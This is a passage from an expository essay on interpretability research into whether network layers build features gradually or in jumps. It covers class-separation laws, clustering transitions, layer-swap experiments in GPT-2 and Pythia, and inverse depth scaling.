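Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argued that in ResNets and the related highway networks, a group of successive layers refines its estimates of the same features. They considered the textbook picture of ever more abstract layers incomplete for these networks. For example, if each layer removes half of the remaining error, the estimate of a feature that should be 1 goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. Jastrzębski and colleagues (2018) examined a related idea, the iterative inference hypothesis. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, describe it as the idea that each layer moves the activations in a direction that reduces the prediction error.

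He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a simple formula for steady progress in image classifiers. At each layer, they measured class separation, much as Shi, Pan and Dokmanić did:

$$D = \text{Tr}\left(SS_w\, SS_b^{+}\right)$$

Here $SS_w$ is the matrix of variation within classes, $SS_b$ is the matrix of variation between class averages, $SS_b^{+}$ serves as its inverse, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. A small $D$ means that the classes form tight, well-separated groups. In trained networks, $D$ shrank by nearly the same factor $\rho$ at every layer, so that after $l$ layers

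$$D_l \approx \rho^l D_0$$

In a 20-layer network that classified small pictures of clothing, $\rho$ was 0.818, so $D$ halved about every three and a half layers. After 19 layers, it would be about 2 per cent of its value for the raw images. By this formula, each layer removes the same proportion of the remaining $D$, so layer 1 removes 18 per cent of the original $D$ and layer 19 removes 0.5 per cent. A plot of $D$ itself would therefore show most of the decrease in the early layers.

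The fit was very close. In nine plain feed-forward networks with different depths and training methods, the correlation between layer number and the logarithm of $D$ was −0.997 or stronger. The law also held in AlexNet and other convolutional networks, and in ResNets when He and Su measured whole blocks of layers. But $D$ was calculated from the training images. The pattern also appears only late in training, starting after about 100 passes through the data in the 20-layer network. Earlier in training, the first layers tend to learn faster than the last ones. Layers also have to be wide enough, since a network with only 20 neurons per layer didn't separate the classes well.

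He and Su didn't explain why the law holds. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) analyses deep linear networks, where the variation within classes also shrinks geometrically from layer to layer. A linear network can't compute non-linear features such as XOR, however many layers it has. It can only strengthen some directions and weaken others. So classes can separate steadily without any layer computing a new non-linear feature, and the law may partly describe how networks discard irrelevant variation.

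### A jump that steady progress could cause

Other measurements of image networks show a sudden change. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, studied how densely the activations for ImageNet photographs are packed in different regions of activation space. The early layers merged all the photographs into a single cluster. Later layers split this cluster in an order that followed the categories' meanings. Clusters for single categories appeared only near the output, in a very sharp transition that the researchers compared to droplets forming in a liquid. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) places the transition between layers 142 and 153 of ResNet-152, where clusters for animals and for artifacts break up into small clusters of one class each. Even this sharp transition takes about ten layers,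 or 7 per cent of the network's depth.

Steady separation can produce a jump of this kind. If two equally common classes have activations along a line, each in a bell-shaped distribution of the same width, their combined distribution has two peaks only when the class averages are more than two standard deviations apart, or equivalently, when $D$ is below 1. If $D$ starts at 4 and every layer multiplies it by 0.818, it is 1.20 after layer 6 and 0.98 after layer 7. The second peak therefore appears at layer 7, although that layer reduces $D$ by the same factor as the others. If hundreds of classes cross this threshold within a few layers, hundreds of clusters will appear almost at once.

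This may not be what happened in ResNet-152, because He and Su studied different networks from Doimo and colleagues. But it shows that the two groups' findings are compatible, and that counting clusters can make a gradual process look sudden.

### Ten thousand features of one image network

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, came closer to measuring individual features. They trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet and used a dictionary method to extract 10,000 features from its penultimate layer. They then trained linear probes to read each feature from earlier layers, and gave it a complexity score of

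$$K = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} I_l$$

where $n$ is the number of layers they probed and $I_l$ is how much information about the feature a probe can extract from layer $l$. Features that a probe can already read from early layers get a low score, and features that it can read only near the end get a high one. Colours such as those of sky and sea were among the simplest features, along with lines and watermarks. Whiskers and insect legs were the most complex.

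The score doesn't distinguish a feature built gradually from one built suddenly. Suppose there are ten layers and we scale $I_l$ so that 1 means fully readable. A feature that is unreadable through layer 5 and fully readable from layer 6 on has a score of 0.5. So does a feature whose readability rises in equal steps from 0 at layer 1 to 1 at layer 10.

Fel and colleagues compared the two branches of each block in the ResNet to see where features form. One branch passes the block's input on unchanged, and the other applies new computation to it. They measured how closely each branch's activations matched the final values of the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features. For the simple features, the unchanged branch contained nearly all the information after about the third block, so later blocks mostly passed these features along. For the complex features, the match improved gradually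 in both branches.

This gradual improvement is evidence that complex features take more layers to form, but it doesn't show that each one forms gradually. The improvement is for a group of 100 features, and each could appear suddenly in a different block. Sequential composition, as with the curve detectors, could also produce gradual improvement if lines and curves already partly match a feature for insect legs.

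The layer at which a feature becomes readable can also change during training. Fel and colleagues found that complex features generally emerged later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between complexity and time to emerge. Among the 1 per cent of features that most influenced the network's decisions, average complexity fell during training. They compare this to sedimentation, because the important features become readable at earlier layers and later layers can build on them.

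### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues tested how much the layers of language models depend on one another. They deleted a single layer or swapped two neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Swapping two layers gives information that deleting one doesn't. In the earlier AND example, swapping layers 1 and 2 changes nothing under parallel splitting, since both compute C from A and B. Under amplification, layer 2 now runs first, when there is no C to strengthen, so C ends at 0.75, whereas deleting layer 1 would leave it at 0. If one layer computes A and B and the next computes C from them, swapping the two layers or deleting either one removes C completely.

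The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their accuracy after these interventions. Removing or moving the first layer ruined performance, as did swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage, and swapping did less than deleting. Most neighbouring layers in the middle of a model therefore don't seem to depend heavily on each other's output. However, a layer may still depend on one ten layers earlier, because swapping neighbours usually leaves those two layers in the same order. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, perhaps because it was trained with dropout or because each of its layers has fewer parameters.

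Together with other measurements, these results led Lad and colleagues to propose four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens; great damage from deletion |
| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | Probes improve, but the next-token prediction hardly does |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | More neurons that promote particular tokens |
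| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | More neurons that suppress tokens than promote them |

The stages differ in the type of work that layers do, and the work within a stage can still be gradual. Lad and colleagues cite earlier research in which probes for places and dates improved dramatically but smoothly across the layers they assign to feature engineering. They also caution that the boundaries are fuzzy, several stages can happen at once, and individual tokens may follow a different course.

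### Phases in the shape of the activations

Several studies look for stages in the geometry of the activations. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises work by Emily Cheng and colleagues on five language models. Each activation vector had 4,096 entries, but the vectors varied along only tens of dimensions. The number of dimensions peaked in the middle layers, where grammar and meaning were easier to read with probes but surface details were harder. The peak did not appear in untrained models or on random text, so it probably reflects something the models learned.

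Lombardo and colleagues divided the layers of eight language models into three phases. At each layer, they found the directions in the residual stream that matter most for reading the eventual next token, and compared them with those at the next layer. The similarity rose, stayed nearly level and then fell, and these phases took up an average of 20, 59 and 21 per cent of the layers. In the first phase, the model's activations spread over more dimensions, and the share of positions where the eventual token was already the leading candidate rose from 20 to 35 per cent. In the middle phase, the model narrowed down the candidates, and in the last it put the chosen token into the form that its final readout uses.

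In deeper models, most of the extra layers were in the middle phase. Each extra layer lengthened that phase by about 0.9 layers in the Qwen2.5 models and 0.6 in the OLMo2 models, while the last phase hardly grew. The extra layers therefore seem to be used mostly for choosing between candidates the model has already found.

The method looks for one change of slope in each half of the curve and would find two in any broad hump, so the phase boundaries aren't evidence of jumps. The eventual token's rank as a candidate improved continuously through all three phases. Other methods also put the boundaries elsewhere. The third of the four stages proposed by Lad and colleagues begins about halfway through the model, in the middle of the longest phase described by Lombardo and colleagues. The two groups studied different models and quantities, but a sudden change throughout the network would probably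 be visible with both methods.

The size of a layer's write is also a poor measure of its progress. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) approximated the change from one layer to the next with simple maps that act on each token separately. These maps captured most of the change in direction. Yoo then replaced the real layer with the approximation and ran the rest of the model. The model's output tended to change more where the approximation was worse. The correlation averaged over 0.8 in five of seven small models and 0.32 in the weakest case. Larger errors would be expected to change the output more, so this isn't very surprising. But the results suggest that much of what a layer writes is easy to approximate, and that two layers with writes of the same size can contribute very different amounts of new computation.

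### Easy tokens and hard tokens

Predictions for different tokens also develop at different depths. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) read next-token predictions from each layer of four language models, after applying a trained correction for that layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 per cent of the time at the first layer and about a third of the time at the last. About 80 per cent of these early guesses later changed. Early layers have little context available, so a common token is a good guess, which later layers refine.

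The final answer first became the leading candidate around layer 5 for words such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. When Pythia-6.9B recalled a fact with a three-token answer, the first token became the leading candidate at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Because this depth varies so much between tokens, a smooth average over them could hide sudden steps, as with the dictionary entries.

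The result for "the" is partly an artefact, because a common word that is the top prediction by default will seem to have been predicted early whenever it turns out to be right. This is less of a concern because Gupta and colleagues found the same order when they recorded the last time a token became the top prediction.

They also found two steps in how models answer multiple-choice questions. In roughly the first half of the model, the valid options become the top candidates, and later layers choose between them. To check this, they copied activations from a question about whether a text was positive or negative into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it after the transition. This is good evidence that the activations contain different information before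 and after the transition, but it doesn't prove that the change is sudden. The model can only give one answer, so a gradual change in the strength of the options could switch that answer at a single layer.

### Do deeper models take more steps?

If models used additional layers to build on the results of earlier ones, deeper models should compute features that shallower ones can't. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) looked for evidence of this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, and most of its tests used ten school maths problems.

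They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the writes of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed them considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though the second-half layers were just as important for the model's output. The second-half layers also had little effect on the model's computation at later tokens. So they seem to work mostly independently, each improving the prediction from information already in the stream. Of the four cases, this fits parallel splitting or single-layer construction better than amplification or sequential composition, where later writes depend on earlier ones.

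The measurement could miss dependencies between individual features, though. If a feature accounts for 1 per cent of the squared length of a layer's write, losing that feature changes the write by only 10 per cent. A more targeted version of the test did find some pairs of layers, often far apart, that build on each other.

Csordás and colleagues then asked whether harder problems use later layers. They calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later computation. In tests with 20 examples at each level, the score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of steps in questions that link several facts. So the models don't seem to use more layers when a problem has more steps. They may still combine a few steps within a fixed range of layers, as in the Dallas example, where neurons for the state influence neurons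 for its capital.

When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, the models did use later layers for later steps. The effect was stronger in a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, and when training didn't require the model to predict the text of the question. Llama's limited composition may therefore result partly from what it was trained to predict.

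Finally, they compared Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. If the larger model used its later layers for entirely new computation, the smaller model's activations should have predicted those layers' activations poorly. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers in smaller steps.

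A network can change less at each layer without building each feature more gradually. Suppose a 20-layer model and a 50-layer model build the same 100 features, each in a single layer. The first builds five per layer and the second builds two. Layers at the same relative depth then have the same features, though each layer of the deeper model adds fewer.

### Averaging over similar layers

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer an explanation in which many layers do contribute to the same result. Suppose each of $\ell$ layers estimates the same change to the stream and writes $1/\ell$ of its estimate. If the layers' errors are independent and have a typical size of $\sigma$, the error of the total is $\sigma/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of this error, so

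$$\text{loss due to limited depth} \propto \frac{\sigma^2}{\ell}$$

Doubling the number of layers would halve this part of the loss. The main alternative is that layers follow a smooth path in small steps, as in the limit that Chizat studied. In that case, theory predicts that the loss of a fully trained network is typically inversely proportional to the cube of depth, so doubling the layers would cut it to an eighth.

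To compare these predictions with real models, Liu and colleagues fitted separate terms for width, depth and training data to about 200 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models. The loss due to limited depth fell as $1/\ell^{1.2}$, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent. This exponent is close to the one predicted for averaging and far from 3.

The activations also fitted this explanation. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers rotated the residual stream by similar small angles for 99.6 per cent of tokens. The remaining tokens that the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents, which barely changed in the middle layers. In deeper Pythia models, the average angle was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The updates from neighbouring layers pointed in only weakly related directions, whereas steps along a smooth path would point in similar directions.

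Liu and colleagues helped separate the two explanations by training small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When all layers of the 128-layer network had the same weights, its computation followed a smooth path, and the exponent for the small networks rose from about 1 early in training to about 3. When its layers had unrelated random weights, the exponent stayed close to 1, and the small networks' activations changed much as they do in language models.

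If this explanation is right, many features in the middle layers are probably examples of parallel splitting. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other mechanisms with the same scaling. For example, suppose each layer builds 100 different features, the network builds the most useful ones first, and lacking the $k$-th most useful feature adds $1/k^2$ to the loss. With $\ell$ layers, the missing features add about $1/(100\ell)$, so doubling the depth would still halve the loss, even though every feature is built in one layer. Adding layers should then have a similar effect to adding neurons to each layer, so width and depth should appear together in one term of the formula for the loss. A formula with separate terms fitted the Chinchilla results with an average error of 0.4 per cent, which counts somewhat against this alternative.

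It is also unclear why the layers become similar. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) examines whether the cause is the non-linearity of attention, which earlier theories of depth scaling had simplified to a linear form.

Averaging could coexist with jumps. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging inside each group. They repeated the causal tracing experiment on the Space Needle with Pythia-12B and found an earlier group of layers that retrieves information about the landmark and a later group that extracts "Seattle". Within each group, the effect of restoring a single activation varied irregularly from layer to layer, as one would expect if many noisy layers contribute. The landmark information and the city would then each build up over several layers, but getting the city from the landmark information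 would still be sequential composition.
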